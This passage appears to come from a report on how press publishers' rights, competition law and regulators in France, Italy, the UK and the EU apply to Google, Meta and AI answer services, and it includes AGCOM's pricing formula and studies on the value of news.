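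Five French organisations announced their own complaint on 29 October. They represent magazines, the specialised press, independent news sites, online publishers and digital marketing businesses. Google had launched AI Overviews in France only on 22 July, and the groups say they are sending the Commission evidence gathered since then. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* that the groups have not published the complaint and that their statement includes no traffic figures. They say publishers have no "effective control" over the use of their articles, almost five months after Google promised a worldwide opt-out. The investigation could end in binding changes, or in fines of up to 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

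Google can answer that it now offers the choice publishers wanted, and that it has no duty to show anyone's website. Search Engine Land's *Google vs publishers* describes some search marketing specialists who take the second view. This reply would be stronger from a company with competitors, but a newspaper that dislikes Google's terms has no other search engine that could send it a comparable number of readers.

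The British authority has gone further than the Commission. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the authority impose rules without first proving an abuse. Besides offering the opt-out, Google must give publishers figures on how users engage with their articles in AI features and must attribute those articles clearly. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) followed on 17 June and obliges Google to rank results by objective and non-discriminatory criteria, including in AI features. A newspaper that fears punishment for opting out can rely on this rule as well.

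Many publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler with ordinary tools and see in their own records how often it visited. The CMA thought this would work about as well as better controls but cost much more. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and a second crawler on that scale would burden websites as well as Google. The CMA added that publishers still could not see what Google did with a page after collecting it, so a regulator would have to check Google's systems anyway. Microsoft, which competes with Google in search, also called separation disproportionate.

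The CMA did not order Google to pay for articles, but it expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers' bargaining position and will watch whether Google signs more deals with them. Two respondents to its consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued that an opt-out would be ineffective and that the UK should make licensing mandatory instead. They said that Article 15 already let EU publishers refuse or demand a fee, but that Google's greater bargaining power had undermined this right. The bargaining example partly supports them, because rivals' reports still hold the price down even after an opt-out removes the penalty that pushes it below zero.

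Meta faces a similar complaint. Euronews' *Regno Unito indaga Meta su condizioni sfruttatrici per i media* (2026) reports that the CMA opened an inquiry in October into whether Meta was imposing exploitative new terms for using media content in its products, including AI, without giving publishers a proper choice. A newspaper that relies on Facebook to reach readers could be as reluctant to refuse Meta as it is to refuse Google. Italy's competition authority is investigating Meta for another kind of tying, building its AI assistant into WhatsApp, but *Innovation or Infringement* (Davies, 2026) explains that this case concerns the choice left to WhatsApp's users, not to publishers.

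Competition law offers publishers much less against smaller AI companies. ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, argues that competition law cannot guarantee publishers payment whenever summaries reduce their traffic, and that it gives regulators little reason to act against an AI company that is not dominant. On this view, disputes with such companies belong mainly to copyright and licensing, and the stronger competition concern is that Google may shut out other AI providers by building summaries into its search engine. If the Portuguese newspaper cannot agree a price with Anthropic or Mistral, it will have to rely on copyright, Article 15 and its ability to block crawlers.

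## The duty to negotiate and to disclose data

Article 15 lets a publisher refuse the use of its articles, but it does not oblige a search engine or AI company to reply, explain an offer or reveal what it earns from news. France and Italy have both added such duties. The French competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, ordered Google and later Meta to negotiate because it thought each probably held a dominant position. Italian copyright law requires any online service that uses press articles to negotiate. An AI company that dominates no market is unlikely to face an order like the French ones, but the Italian law could still apply to it.

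### Free licences, then an order to talk

France adopted its law on the press-publisher right in July 2019, three months after the directive. The law took effect on 24 October and went further than the directive by requiring online services to give publishers the information they need to assess payment. Google then announced that it would stop showing extracts, photographs and videos unless publishers let it use them for free. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Related rights*, the vast majority agreed, and their terms became worse than before the law because the new licences allowed Google to show more of their articles.

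Google had done much the same in Germany in 2014. This time two publishers' associations and the news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) complained to the competition authority, which issued interim measures in April 2020. These are temporary orders that a regulator can impose before it decides whether a company has broken the law. Google had about 90 per cent of the French search market, and search engines supplied between 26 and 90 per cent of the visits that 32 French titles received from other sites, so publishers could not risk losing their extracts. The law allowed publishers to license their articles for free, but the authority objected that Google had turned this option into a general rule by offering nothing else.

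Google now had to negotiate in good faith with any publisher or news agency that asked, and offer payment within three months. The offer had to cover all use since 24 October 2019. During the talks, Google had to keep showing extracts and pictures in the way each publisher chose, and the talks could not affect how it indexed, ranked or presented anyone's articles.

This last duty changes the result of the bargaining example in the previous section. When refusal cost the newspaper €20,000 in lost search visits, the price was minus €3,000. If refusal costs it nothing, the price is €7,000. But the protection lasted only as long as the talks. If Google could drop a publisher's extracts the day after talks failed, the publisher would still be negotiating under the threat of losing search visits.

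### Talks about the wrong thing

In July 2021 the Autorité de la concurrence fined Google €500 million for how it negotiated with press publishers. According to the authority's *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies*, Google would discuss payment only as part of a new product called Showcase, which required publishers to select articles and supply long extracts or whole texts. Google put no separate price on the extracts it was already showing.

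Google also counted only the advertising revenue from search pages that displayed articles, leaving out its other services and all indirect revenue, such as the value of the data it collects when news brings people to its pages. It refused to pay news agencies for material that appeared in other publishers' articles. It also refused to pay titles without an official certificate for political and general news, although by its own estimates those titles brought it more direct revenue than the certified ones. It supplied information about Google News and Discover, its personalised feed, only days before the deadline. The magazine *L'Express* told the authority that Google had given it no formula or data to support its offer.

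By then the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (APIG), which represents more than 300 French newspapers, had signed an agreement with Google. The authority decided that the agreement did not prove Google had negotiated in good faith, because the publishers were in a weaker position and knew much less than Google about what their articles were worth. An AI developer could meet the same objection if it cited its existing licences as evidence that it treats publishers fairly.

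The authority threatened Google with penalties of up to €900,000 a day unless it made new offers within two months of a request. Google later proposed commitments, which the authority made binding in June 2022 when it closed the main case. According to the Autorité de la concurrence's *The Autorité accepts Google's commitments to create a framework for negotiating*, Google must disclose how often it shows publishers' articles, how often people click on them, and what it earns in France. It must do so within ten working days, or fifteen for a group of publishers. Google has another fifteen working days to answer requests for more information. An independent trustee supervises the process and alone sees the most sensitive figures, such as Google's revenue from search advertising. Google must make an offer within three months and negotiate over Showcase separately.

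If the talks fail, the publisher can ask arbitrators to set the amount and have Google pay the arbitrators' fees. The 2020 order did not provide for arbitration. A company that expects arbitrators to set a price gains little by delaying, and the publisher no longer has to choose between Google's last offer and nothing. However, arbitration depends on a commitment Google itself made after it was fined half a billion euros. The commitments run for five years, until June 2027, and the authority can renew them once.

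The authority never formally found that Google had abused its position. As the Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Google and the French neighbouring rights saga* (2024) points out, the authority's fines punished Google for breaking orders and commitments. A regulator repeating the French approach against another company would have to make its own case for dominance and probable abuse.

### The fine that included Bard

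In March 2024 the Autorité de la concurrence fined Google a further €250 million for breaking four of its seven commitments. According to the authority's *Decision 24-D-03 of March 15, 2024* (2025), Google paid nothing for headlines and gave indirect revenue only a marginal role in its offers, although the authority had found that indirect revenue made up the largest share. Google had also set a minimum below which a publisher received nothing, and the authority could find no link between the data Google handed over and the sums it offered.

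The other breaches concerned Bard, the chatbot that Google launched in France in July 2023 and later renamed Gemini. *Related rights*, the Autorité de la concurrence's announcement of the fine, describes three uses of press articles: to train the model, to ground its answers through Google Search, and to display those answers. Google had not told the publishers or the authority about any of them. Until Google introduced Google-Extended on 28 September 2023, a publisher could keep its articles out of Bard only by blocking Google's crawling, which would also have removed them from Search, Discover and Google News.

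The authority left open whether the press-publisher right covers AI services. It could still fine Google, because the company's commitments already required it to be transparent in negotiations and to keep them separate from its other dealings with publishers. Enforcing transparency before settling the scope of the right suits publishers, who can hardly argue that a use needs their permission if they do not know about it. But this worked only because Google was already under supervision, whereas OpenAI and Mistral had made no such commitments.

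Google did not contest the facts, which brought the case under a settlement procedure, but this is not the same as admitting them. The finding that Bard sent queries to Google Search nevertheless supports Szpunar's assumption that retrieval produced the answer about the dolphins. It is also hard to reconcile with Google's argument in the dolphin case that the chatbot does not retrieve copies of articles.

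### The July 2026 order against Meta

On 8 July 2026, the Autorité de la concurrence again issued interim measures, this time against Meta. The complainants were APIG and the Société des droits voisins de la presse (DVP), a collecting society for publishers and news agencies (Autorité de la concurrence, *Related rights*, 2026). The authority dealt with DVP's complaint in a companion decision (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026).

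Meta had paid APIG's members under an agreement signed in 2021. Most of the money was for Facebook News, a separate tab for articles, which Meta closed in France in December 2023. When the rest of the agreement expired on 31 January 2025, the payments stopped, although Meta kept showing the articles. Its opening offer for a new agreement was 70 to 80 per cent below the old total.

The Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026) explains how Meta arrived at that offer. For two weeks in the second half of 2024, Meta showed a sample of French Facebook users plain blue links instead of its usual, more elaborate news links, and measured how many fewer sessions they had. It applied the percentage fall to Facebook's French revenue. It then counted only the share that came from links posted by ordinary users, arguing that publishers who post their own articles accept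 terms of service that include a free licence.

APIG could check Meta's calculations but not the assumptions behind them. Meta did not explain how it had chosen the sample or why it had measured sessions. APIG waited more than nine months for the French revenue of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and then received only ranges. When the authority heard the case in April 2026, APIG still did not know how often its members' articles appeared on Meta's services or how often people clicked on them.

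Meta argued that it could not have done serious harm because it sends publishers few visitors. The authority concluded that lower traffic makes the harm worse, because a service that keeps readers on its own pages collects the advertising revenue and leaves the publisher with no visits to earn from. This reasoning is close to what publishers say about AI answers, and it is the most useful part of the decision for them. However, a publisher that receives few visits from a service also loses little by leaving it, which makes it harder to show that the service forced its terms on the publisher. The authority answered that competition law does not require a high degree of dependence. For social networks, it could also answer that a publisher cannot easily stop Facebook's users from posting links to its articles. That answer is weaker for AI companies, because a publisher can at least try to block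 their crawlers.

Under the order, Meta must negotiate in good faith over every service that reuses protected articles, and any agreement must apply retroactively from 1 February 2025. Meta had fifteen days to hand over its data, provided that APIG agreed to keep it confidential. It must not make members' articles less visible during the talks, and it must report to the authority every month. The authority rejected APIG's request to set a deadline for a deal because it has no legal power to make the parties agree. It also rejected APIG's request to revive the old payments because that would have prejudged the price.

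The authority's decision mentions Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, in its description of the company, and Meta has signed separate contracts for it with some publishers. But the authority did not decide whether the chatbot's answers reuse protected articles. The duty to disclose data is narrower than the duty to negotiate in one respect, because Meta must provide usage figures for all its services but revenue figures only for its social networks.

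Stanciuc (2026) reports in *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* that a French press association asked the authority in August to treat Google's AI Overviews in the same way. Stanciuc describes the Meta order as requiring a payment plan, but an identical order would only require Google to negotiate and disclose its figures. The association could also argue that Google must already negotiate with it, because the 2022 commitments cover any reproduction of protected articles on Google's services. Google could reply that an AI Overview that states a few facts reproduces nothing, and under Szpunar's test Google would often be right.

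French legislators want Arcom, the broadcasting and digital regulator, to take over part of this work. Under a bill that the National Assembly passed in March 2026 and the Senate amended in June, publishers could ask Arcom to order a platform to release data, and Arcom could set the payment if talks failed. A joint committee of the two chambers had not yet examined the bill when the authority ruled on Meta.

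### Italy's procedure

Suppose an Italian newspaper finds that an AI answer service regularly retells its articles closely enough to need permission. If the newspaper asks for payment, the service must open negotiations. During the negotiations, the service may not reduce the visibility of the newspaper's articles in search results. It must also give the newspaper, and the Italian communications regulator AGCOM, the data needed to work out fair compensation.

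If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, either can go to AGCOM, which calculates one using criteria it published in January 2023. The criteria start from the service's advertising revenue and take account of the visits it sends. Di Giorgi (2026), in *Meta v. AGCOM*, writes that AGCOM's figure is a benchmark for further talks and does not bind the parties, so the newspaper can obtain a figure and still not be paid. Di Giorgi works for AGCOM, so this modest account of its powers is probably reliable.

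AGCOM can fine a service that withholds data up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover. Meta's turnover in 2025 was about $201 billion, so if AGCOM counted the whole group, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. For an AI company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum would be €200,000, which might be less than the cost of building a system to track every article its model uses.

Wolters Kluwer's *Rebalancing imbalances in the Digital Economy* lists Belgium, Czechia and Poland among the countries that have also added negotiating duties or given a public authority a role. A service operating across the EU therefore has to follow several sets of rules, and a publisher's position depends on the country in which it deals with the service.

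### What the Meta judgment allows

Meta asked a court in Lazio, the region around Rome, to annul AGCOM's criteria, arguing that Italy had gone beyond the directive and restricted its freedom to conduct a business. The Lazio court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled on 12 May 2026 that EU law can accommodate the Italian system. In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-797/23* (2026), the Court reasoned that only the service knows what it earns, or expects to earn, from using articles, so a publisher without that data negotiates from a weaker position. It also reasoned that a service that hid articles during the talks could pressure the publisher or conceal how much the articles were worth to it.

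The Court allowed payment only in return for an authorisation that the publisher is free to refuse or to give free of charge. A service that does not use the articles does not have to pay. Rosati (2026), in *Italian transposition of press publishers' right may be compatible with EU law*, adds that the duties to disclose data and preserve visibility also do not apply if the service neither uses the articles nor intends to.

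Rosati thinks early commentators were wrong to present the judgment as a victory for the press over large technology companies. In her view, it also rules out proposals to let AI developers train on protected works without consent as long as they pay. The judgment does stop a member state from replacing the exclusive right in Article 15 with a right to payment. Her wider conclusion is less secure because EU legislators could amend the directive the judges were interpreting, and that directive already permits some copying without consent under the text and data mining exception.

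In October the Lazio court rejected Meta's challenge. In a statement carried by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Editoria*, the president of Fieg, the Italian newspaper publishers' federation, welcomed the ruling and hoped that AGCOM's rules would now take full effect, more than three years after AGCOM published its criteria.

The Court of Justice of the European Union may soon have to settle how far a state can go in regulating negotiations between publishers and online services. Subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Spotify, among others, have challenged a Belgian law of 2022 that sets up such negotiations. In his opinion of 19 November, Advocate General Szpunar accepted that an administrative authority may supervise the talks and that services may have to supply data. The Court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports that the data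 must not go beyond what is necessary and that publishers must keep them confidential. Both sides must also remain free not to sign a contract. The opinion does not bind the judges, who will rule later.

That freedom could be a problem for the French bill. If Arcom only priced a service's past use of an article, it would be acting like a court awarding damages. But if it could set a price for future use and bind an unwilling service to it, the service would no longer be free to leave. Google's arbitration scheme avoids this problem because Google agreed to it.

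### Visibility in a generated answer

Visibility is easier for a regulator to define on a social network or search page than in a chatbot, which has no fixed page where an article appears. The French order against Meta covers the presentation, prominence and ranking of articles, whether the publisher posted them or a user shared them or pasted in the text. An article's visibility in a chatbot's answer depends on whether the system retrieves it, whether the model draws on it, whether the answer names the newspaper, and where the link appears. The same question can produce a different answer an hour later.

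A newspaper could measure its visibility in an AI service by asking the same questions repeatedly. Suppose, in a hypothetical test, the service cites the newspaper in 30 of 100 answers before it asks for payment and in 12 afterwards. The drop might be retaliation, or the developer might have replaced its model that week. To help tell which, the newspaper could compare its result with those of similar newspapers that are not negotiating. If their average fell from 30 to 27, a change that affected everyone would explain three of the 18 lost citations and leave 15 unexplained. If the newspaper's own figure had fallen only from 30 to 25, chance could easily account for it. The French orders let Google and Meta improve their services during talks as long as the changes do not harm publishers, and a regulator would need such a comparison to apply that rule to a model update.

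The Italian rule might not apply to a chatbot, since it protects visibility "in search results". Google's AI Mode looks like a search result, and ChatGPT increasingly does too, but a customer service assistant that fetches a news article does not.

A more basic problem is that publishers do not always want to be visible in generated answers. Keeping the bridge article in ordinary search results protects the Portuguese newspaper's visits while it negotiates. If the article stays in an AI answer that replaces it, the service continues to use it and the newspaper continues to lose visits until the talks end. Back payment can make up for some of this, as in the French orders. Without it, the newspaper would do better to withdraw the article from the answers and insist that its search listing keep its place. The 2020 order gives some support to this approach, because it required Google to display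 articles in the way the publisher had chosen. The duty to preserve visibility protects publishers much less when a company has no search engine, as with Mistral, because they got few visits from it to begin with.

### Which data a developer would disclose

French regulators have listed the data that publishers need from search engines and social networks. The table adapts the items to AI answers.

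| Search engine or social network | AI answer service |
|---|---|
| How often it showed the publisher's articles | How often it fetched them, and how many answers it wrote with their text in the model's input |
| Clicks on the articles | Clicks on links to the publisher, and the number of answers that used an article without linking to it |
| Whether people interacted with the articles and came back to the service | Follow-up questions on the same story, and whether people returned to ask about the news |
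| Revenue in the country | Advertising beside answers, subscriptions, and fees from software firms that buy web search |
| Data collected about people who saw the articles | Data collected from people who asked about the news |
| Rules for displaying articles, and changes to them | Rules for choosing sources and placing links, and changes to them |

A developer should be able to provide most of what the first two rows list. Its software selects the pages it passes to the model, so the developer can record them. These records would fill the main gap in the figures Google began giving site owners in December, which leave out answers that use an article without linking to it.

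The record would not show how much each article contributed to an answer. If the model received six articles and wrote three sentences, the developer knows that the newspaper supplied one of the six but may not know whether any sentence came from it. The developer might have better evidence if it followed Cornelißen's advice and compared each answer with its sources to avoid copying them. The newspaper would have good reason to ask for the results, which would show how closely the answers followed its articles.

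Revenue from news is harder to disclose because a subscriber who pays €20 a month may use a chatbot mostly for letters and computer code and ask about the news only twice, and the accounts don't show what those two questions earned. When Anthropic sells web search to a logistics firm, Anthropic knows which articles it fetched, but only the logistics firm knows whether drivers saw the answer or clicked a link. A disclosure duty that binds only one of the two companies would therefore produce only some of the figures.

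Szpunar's limit in the Belgian case would probably exclude some requests. Totals for each publisher seem necessary for setting a price, but the full text of people's questions seems unnecessary and could reveal private matters. A developer might also object that its rules for choosing sources are a trade secret. Google made a similar objection about its revenue in France, and the trustee now sees those figures in confidence. An Italian or Belgian regulator could review an AI company's information in the same way.

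Meta's experiment shows the risk of relying on data that only one party can produce. An AI developer could remove news from its answers for a random sample of users and report that their use of the service barely fell. The test might be sound, but to judge it, publishers would need to know how long it ran, how the developer chose the sample, and what replaced the news. If the chatbot answered the same questions from government websites and rewritten copies of the articles, the test would understate the value of reporting to the service.

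The duty to disclose data is also circular. Under the Meta judgment, a service that does not use articles need not disclose anything. Under Szpunar's test, an answer that reports facts from an open page in ordinary words does not need permission. A developer could therefore refuse to open its records on the ground that its answers contain only facts, and the publisher would need those records to prove otherwise. The publisher could collect examples by questioning the chatbot, as Like Company did, but one or two may not be enough. A regulator could solve this problem by examining the records itself and passing on only what the publisher was entitled to see. The Court has accepted that AGCOM may enforce the duty to supply data, but it is less clear whether AGCOM may do so before anyone has established that a service uses articles.

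If the judges follow Szpunar, the duty would not extend to training, since he does not regard training as an online use. The French authority faulted Google for concealing that it had trained Bard on press articles, but it fined Google for breaching its commitments.

### When a service stops using the articles

An AI company can avoid these duties by not using the publisher's content. If other outlets have reported the bridge closure, the service can stop retrieving the newspaper's pages and answer the resident from another source, and it will owe the newspaper nothing from then on.

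Google closed Google News in Spain entirely, but an AI developer could drop only the publishers that asked for money, and the others would notice. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Meta judgment does not address platforms that stop showing a publisher's articles to push it into a free or cheap licence. The ban on reducing visibility during talks would seem to cover a service that drops a publisher partway through negotiations. But the same judgment exempts a service that does not intend to use the articles, and a company could say that it no longer intended to use them.

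The best way to reconcile the two is probably to look at the company's reasons and timing. If a service drops every publisher in a country because it no longer wants to offer news there, it has stopped using the articles. If it drops one newspaper a week after receiving a request for payment and restores it once the newspaper accepts a free licence, it is using its power over visibility as a bargaining tool, which the Court said states may prevent. In less clear cases, a regulator would need the company's internal messages, or a pattern across several publishers, to tell whether the company was withdrawing or bargaining.

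A service that drops a publisher's articles must still pay what it already owes for using them. In France, the talks had to cover the period since October 2019 for Google and since February 2025 for Meta. If an answer service closely retold a newspaper's articles from January to June and dropped them in July, the newspaper could still claim payment for those six months. The right lasts only about two years, so if publishers could claim only for future use, protection for their articles would often expire before the parties agreed. An article published in October 2019, for example, lost its protection at the end of 2021, six months before Google's commitments took effect.

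A dominant company has less freedom to stop using publishers' content. Article 15 lets any service link to articles without permission, but the French authority still objected to Google's threat to remove extracts, because publishers depended on the visits that Google sent them. No regulator could make the same objection to Mistral. If Mistral drops the Portuguese newspaper, the newspaper loses a possible customer but few if any visits, so the harm depends on what the licence would have paid.

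## How a payment for news is calculated

Italy has the most detailed public method for pricing a news licence, a formula that its communications regulator, AGCOM, uses to determine fair compensation. AGCOM has applied it to Bing, Facebook and LinkedIn. All three sell advertising around the articles or extracts they show, while many AI answer services do not.

### AGCOM's formula

Article 4 of AGCOM's *Regolamento in materia di individuazione dei criteri di riferimento per la determinazione* (2023), adopted by Decision 3/23/CONS, sets out the calculation. AGCOM takes the advertising revenue that a service earns from using a publisher's articles online, subtracts what the publisher earns from the visits the service sends it, and applies a rate of up to 70 per cent:

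payment = rate × (service's advertising revenue from the articles − publisher's revenue from referred visits)

The table shows this calculation for two services, using invented figures. Both earn €1,000,000 from a publisher's articles, but one sends the publisher many visits and the other sends few.

| | Many visits | Few visits |
|---|---|---|
| Service's advertising revenue from the articles | €1,000,000 | €1,000,000 |
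| Publisher's revenue from referred visits | €600,000 | €50,000 |
| Difference | €400,000 | €950,000 |
| Payment at 70 per cent | €280,000 | €665,000 |
| Publisher's revenue from visits plus payment | €880,000 | €715,000 |

The payment is more than twice as large in the second case, but the publisher's total income is €165,000 lower. It earns €550,000 less from visits, and the larger payment makes up only 70 per cent of that loss. The service has a reason to send visits, because every euro the publisher earns from them cuts the payment by 70 cents. If the visits earn the publisher more than the service earns from the articles, the publisher receives no payment.

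AGCOM's guide to applying the formula, *Nota metodologica per la determinazione dell'equo compenso ex art. 43-bis LDA*, describes the difference as an estimate of the "value gap" between what the two sides gain from each other. The estimate includes only advertising revenue on both sides. AGCOM accepts that services also gain from news indirectly, through the data they collect and the users they attract, but excludes these gains because measuring them would be costly and contentious. The French competition authority, by contrast, expected Google to count indirect revenue.

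To set the rate, AGCOM awards points on seven criteria. The table lists them from most to least heavily weighted, with the maximum points for each, the points AGCOM gave GEDI (the publisher of *La Repubblica* and *La Stampa*) in two decisions, and the points an invented regional newspaper might get.

| Criterion | Maximum | GEDI and Facebook | GEDI and LinkedIn | Regional newspaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
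| Use of the publisher's articles on the service | 20 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Publisher's online audience | 17 | 17 | 17 | 13 |
| Number of journalists | 14 | 14 | 14 | 11 |
| Growth in the publisher's technology investment | 10 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Growth in the service's investment in distributing news | −7 (a discount) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Codes of conduct | 6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Age of the publisher's oldest title | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
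| Rate | 70 per cent | 62 per cent | 65 per cent | 50 per cent |

The regional newspaper in the last column has twelve journalists, dates from 1985 and accounts for 0.3 per cent of news use on the service. Its rate is only twelve points below GEDI's rate for Facebook, because AGCOM gives even the smallest publishers most of the points for audience and staff. The size of a payment therefore depends much more on the revenue figure than on the rate.

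Some criteria have little to do with what a service gains from the news. GEDI got all three points for age because in 2022 it still owned the *Gazzetta di Mantova*, founded in 1664. AGCOM says the formula also serves the public interest in a free and varied press, and that the result is not a regulated price. It says only that it set the 70 per cent ceiling by looking at comparable contracts and then weighing the interests involved.

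AGCOM first asks each side for an offer and endorses one if it meets the criteria, using its formula only if neither does. This should encourage both sides to be reasonable, but it has not worked in AGCOM's decisions on GEDI. AGCOM (2024) rejected both offers in the Bing case, its first decision on a search engine or social network, and did the same with Facebook a year later. LinkedIn made no offer, according to AGCOM's *Delibera 321/25/CONS* (2025). Key4biz reported in July 2025 that Elisa Giomi, the commissioner who voted against the Bing decision, thinks a rate of up to 70 per cent hardens the parties' positions and drives them apart. GEDI did ask Meta for the full 70 per cent.

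### Finding the revenue that comes from news

Companies' accounts don't list advertising revenue from one publisher's articles separately, so someone has to estimate it. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 180/25/CONS* (2025) shows how the regulator did this for GEDI and Facebook. GEDI applied in September 2023 for payment for 2022, and AGCOM decided in July 2025, after several rounds of litigation over its requests for data.

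GEDI had based its offer on public figures because Meta had not supplied its own. It assumed that 16 per cent of Meta's Italian advertising revenue came from news, a figure from a study by the News Media Alliance, an American publishers' association. AGCOM rejected this assumption because the study covered the United States and mostly concerned Google. GEDI had also ignored its own revenue from visits. Meta had withheld the revenue figure its own method depended on, so nobody could check the result.

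AGCOM's regulation bases the fine for withholding data on turnover in the Italian market alone. The maximum fine for Meta would be about €15 million, based on its 2022 advertising revenue in Italy.

AGCOM therefore started from a figure it already had, the €1,471 million that Meta earned from online advertising in Italy in 2022. It narrowed this down first to Facebook, then to news, then to articles covered by the press-publisher right, and finally to GEDI. The published decision blacks out the percentages and the resulting sum. In the table, only the starting figure and the 62 per cent rate are real. The two columns differ only in the share of Facebook's revenue that comes from news.

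| Step | Invented share | If news brings in 3 per cent | If news brings in 16 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's advertising revenue in Italy | | €1,471 million | €1,471 million |
| Facebook's part | 60 per cent | €883 million | €883 million |
| Part from news | 3 or 16 per cent | €26.5 million | €141.3 million |
| Part from protected articles | 40 per cent | €10.6 million | €56.5 million |
| GEDI's part | 10 per cent | €1.06 million | €5.65 million |
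| After subtracting GEDI's revenue from visits | €0.5 million | €0.56 million | €5.15 million |
| Payment at 62 per cent | | €0.35 million | €3.19 million |

The single assumption about news changes the payment ninefold. The two values are not arbitrary, since 16 per cent was GEDI's figure and Meta said that posts with links to news articles make up less than 3 per cent of what people see in their Facebook feeds worldwide. AGCOM also reviewed other estimates:

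| Estimate | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3 per cent | Interactions on Facebook with posts containing news, Canada | Jean-Hugues Roy |
| 8.9 per cent | News as a share of what is on Facebook, Canada | Jean-Hugues Roy |
| 13.2 per cent | Time on Facebook spent on news, United States | Holder and co-authors |
| 20 per cent | The same, with other data on time | Holder and co-authors |

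AGCOM used none of these, because they concern other countries and periods, but it agreed that time was the best measure, since advertisers pay to be where people spend it. It multiplied the average time Italians spent on online news by the share of online news readers who got news on Facebook, then divided the result by the average time people spent on Facebook. With invented figures of 20 minutes, 30 per cent and 40 minutes, news would account for 15 per cent of time on Facebook. AGCOM called its estimate cautious, but it could easily be too high, because the method counts all the online news reading of anyone who gets some news on Facebook as time spent there, including what they read on newspapers' own sites.

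### What Google would lose without news

AGCOM's method calculates the revenue a service earns while people look at news. It does not calculate how much the service would lose without news, which is the figure that matters in a negotiation. Someone who could not read news on Facebook might look at holiday photographs there instead and see the same advertisements.

Google measured the loss directly in the largest experiment of this kind, described in *EU 2025 Report on the value of news content* (Liu, 2025). From 14 November 2024 to 31 January 2025, the company removed 13,409 press websites from Search, Google News and Discover for 1 per cent of its users in Italy, Spain, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Greece, Denmark and Croatia. Another 1 per cent of users saw the usual results. Clicks on the affected sites in Search fell by 97 per cent, so the removal worked.

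In the last four weeks, the number of people using Search each day was 0.77 per cent lower in the group without news. Discover lost 5.47 per cent of its daily users and 2 per cent of its advertising revenue. But Search revenue was 0.02 per cent higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a loss of 0.48 per cent to a gain of 0.52 per cent. Across all Google's services, weighted by their profit margins, the estimate was a loss of 0.03 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Liu suggests that people kept using Google for queries that attract advertisers but used it less for news. This is plausible because search advertisers buy keywords, and few companies want to advertise on searches for news such as a bridge closure.

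Liu (2025), Google's director of economics, says in *Our experiment on the value of European news content* that Google ran the test because reports had vastly overestimated the value of news during its negotiations over the directive. Maher (2025), in *Google news revenue research 'self serving', 'pure propaganda' say industry experts*, collected reactions from publishers and consultants who questioned the design. Google has an obvious interest in a low figure, but the randomised design is sound, and critics need better objections than Google's self-interest.

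In its test, Google removed only publications from the European Economic Area, so users could still find news elsewhere. The sites that gained the most clicks included YouTube, Facebook, Wikipedia and the Argentine news site Infobae. The test therefore measured the value of European newspapers to Google when substitutes remained, some of which may have depended on those newspapers' reporting. Discover was still losing users when the test ended after eleven weeks, and Google projected that the loss would eventually reach 7.3 per cent.

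The data are also consistent with an overall loss of up to 0.49 per cent. If Google earned €10 billion a year in the eight countries (an invented figure), that could be €49 million a year. A finding of "no significant change" therefore doesn't rule out a sum that would matter a great deal to publishers, though it would still be far below most of their claims.

Google's experiment with removing news results for some users did not include France, where the Paris Commercial Court ordered the company to halt it in November 2024, according to slides from Copenhagen Business School (2025).

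### The estimates in the German arbitration

Corint Media, the collecting society formerly called VG Media, has been trying to set a price in Germany. Since summer 2022 it has had cases against Google and Microsoft before the arbitration board of the German Patent and Trade Mark Office, which proposes a fee when a collecting society and a user cannot agree. Reuters' *Google to pay German publishers 3.2 million eur per year on interim basis* (2023) reports that Google and Corint Media agreed on €3.2 million a year until the office decides. Microsoft had accepted an interim payment in 2022, according to slides published by GRUR, a German association for intellectual property law. The slides also report that Ecosia, a small search engine, took a licence from Corint Media that year, and argue that companies without market power behave differently.

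The board held hearings in October and November 2024. Corint Media's *Prüfungsbericht*, its audited report for 2025, says that the parties then filed further submissions, including new studies from Corint Media on how much Google and Microsoft use press articles. In February 2026 Corint Media expected the board to propose amounts well above the interim payments before the summer break. It also recorded €3.2 million in 2025 that users had paid under reservation, and subtracted this before working out what it could distribute, so publishers can still be waiting for their money after an interim payment is made.

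FehrAdvice, a behavioural economics consultancy, carried out one of the studies behind the publishers' case. According to a Corint Media press release on PresseBox, a representative sample of 1,240 people took part online between 25 and 31 March 2025. FehrAdvice showed them two versions of a simulated Google search, one realistic and one without journalistic content. The resulting figure was €1.3 billion, about 400 times the interim payment.

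The simulation has an advantage over Google's test because it can remove all journalism, not only European titles. But participants spent a short time with an imitation of Google and knew they were in a study. People may say they value a search engine more when it includes news and still click on the same advertisements, as Google's experiment suggests they do. Corint Media was also a party to the arbitration when it published the result, so it had as strong an interest in a high figure as Google had in a low one.

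The press release cites two further estimates in support. In 2022 Matthew Elliott of the University of Cambridge put the revenue that Google and Facebook earn from news at around £1 billion a year. Researchers at Columbia University and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, calculated that Google owes American media $10 to 12 billion. AGCOM's Facebook decision cites their work as the study by Holder and co-authors, which multiplies a platform's revenue by the share of time its users spend on news. Like AGCOM's method, it does not measure what the platform would lose.

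The high and low figures mostly measure different things. Google's test measures what the company would lose if it dropped the news, while the publishers estimate how much of its business involves news. Neither is the obviously fair basis for a price. A supermarket would lose few customers by dropping one brand of flour, but it would still expect to pay the miller. In a free negotiation, though, the low figure limits what Google will pay, because it can choose to do without news.

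### Where the formula breaks for generated answers

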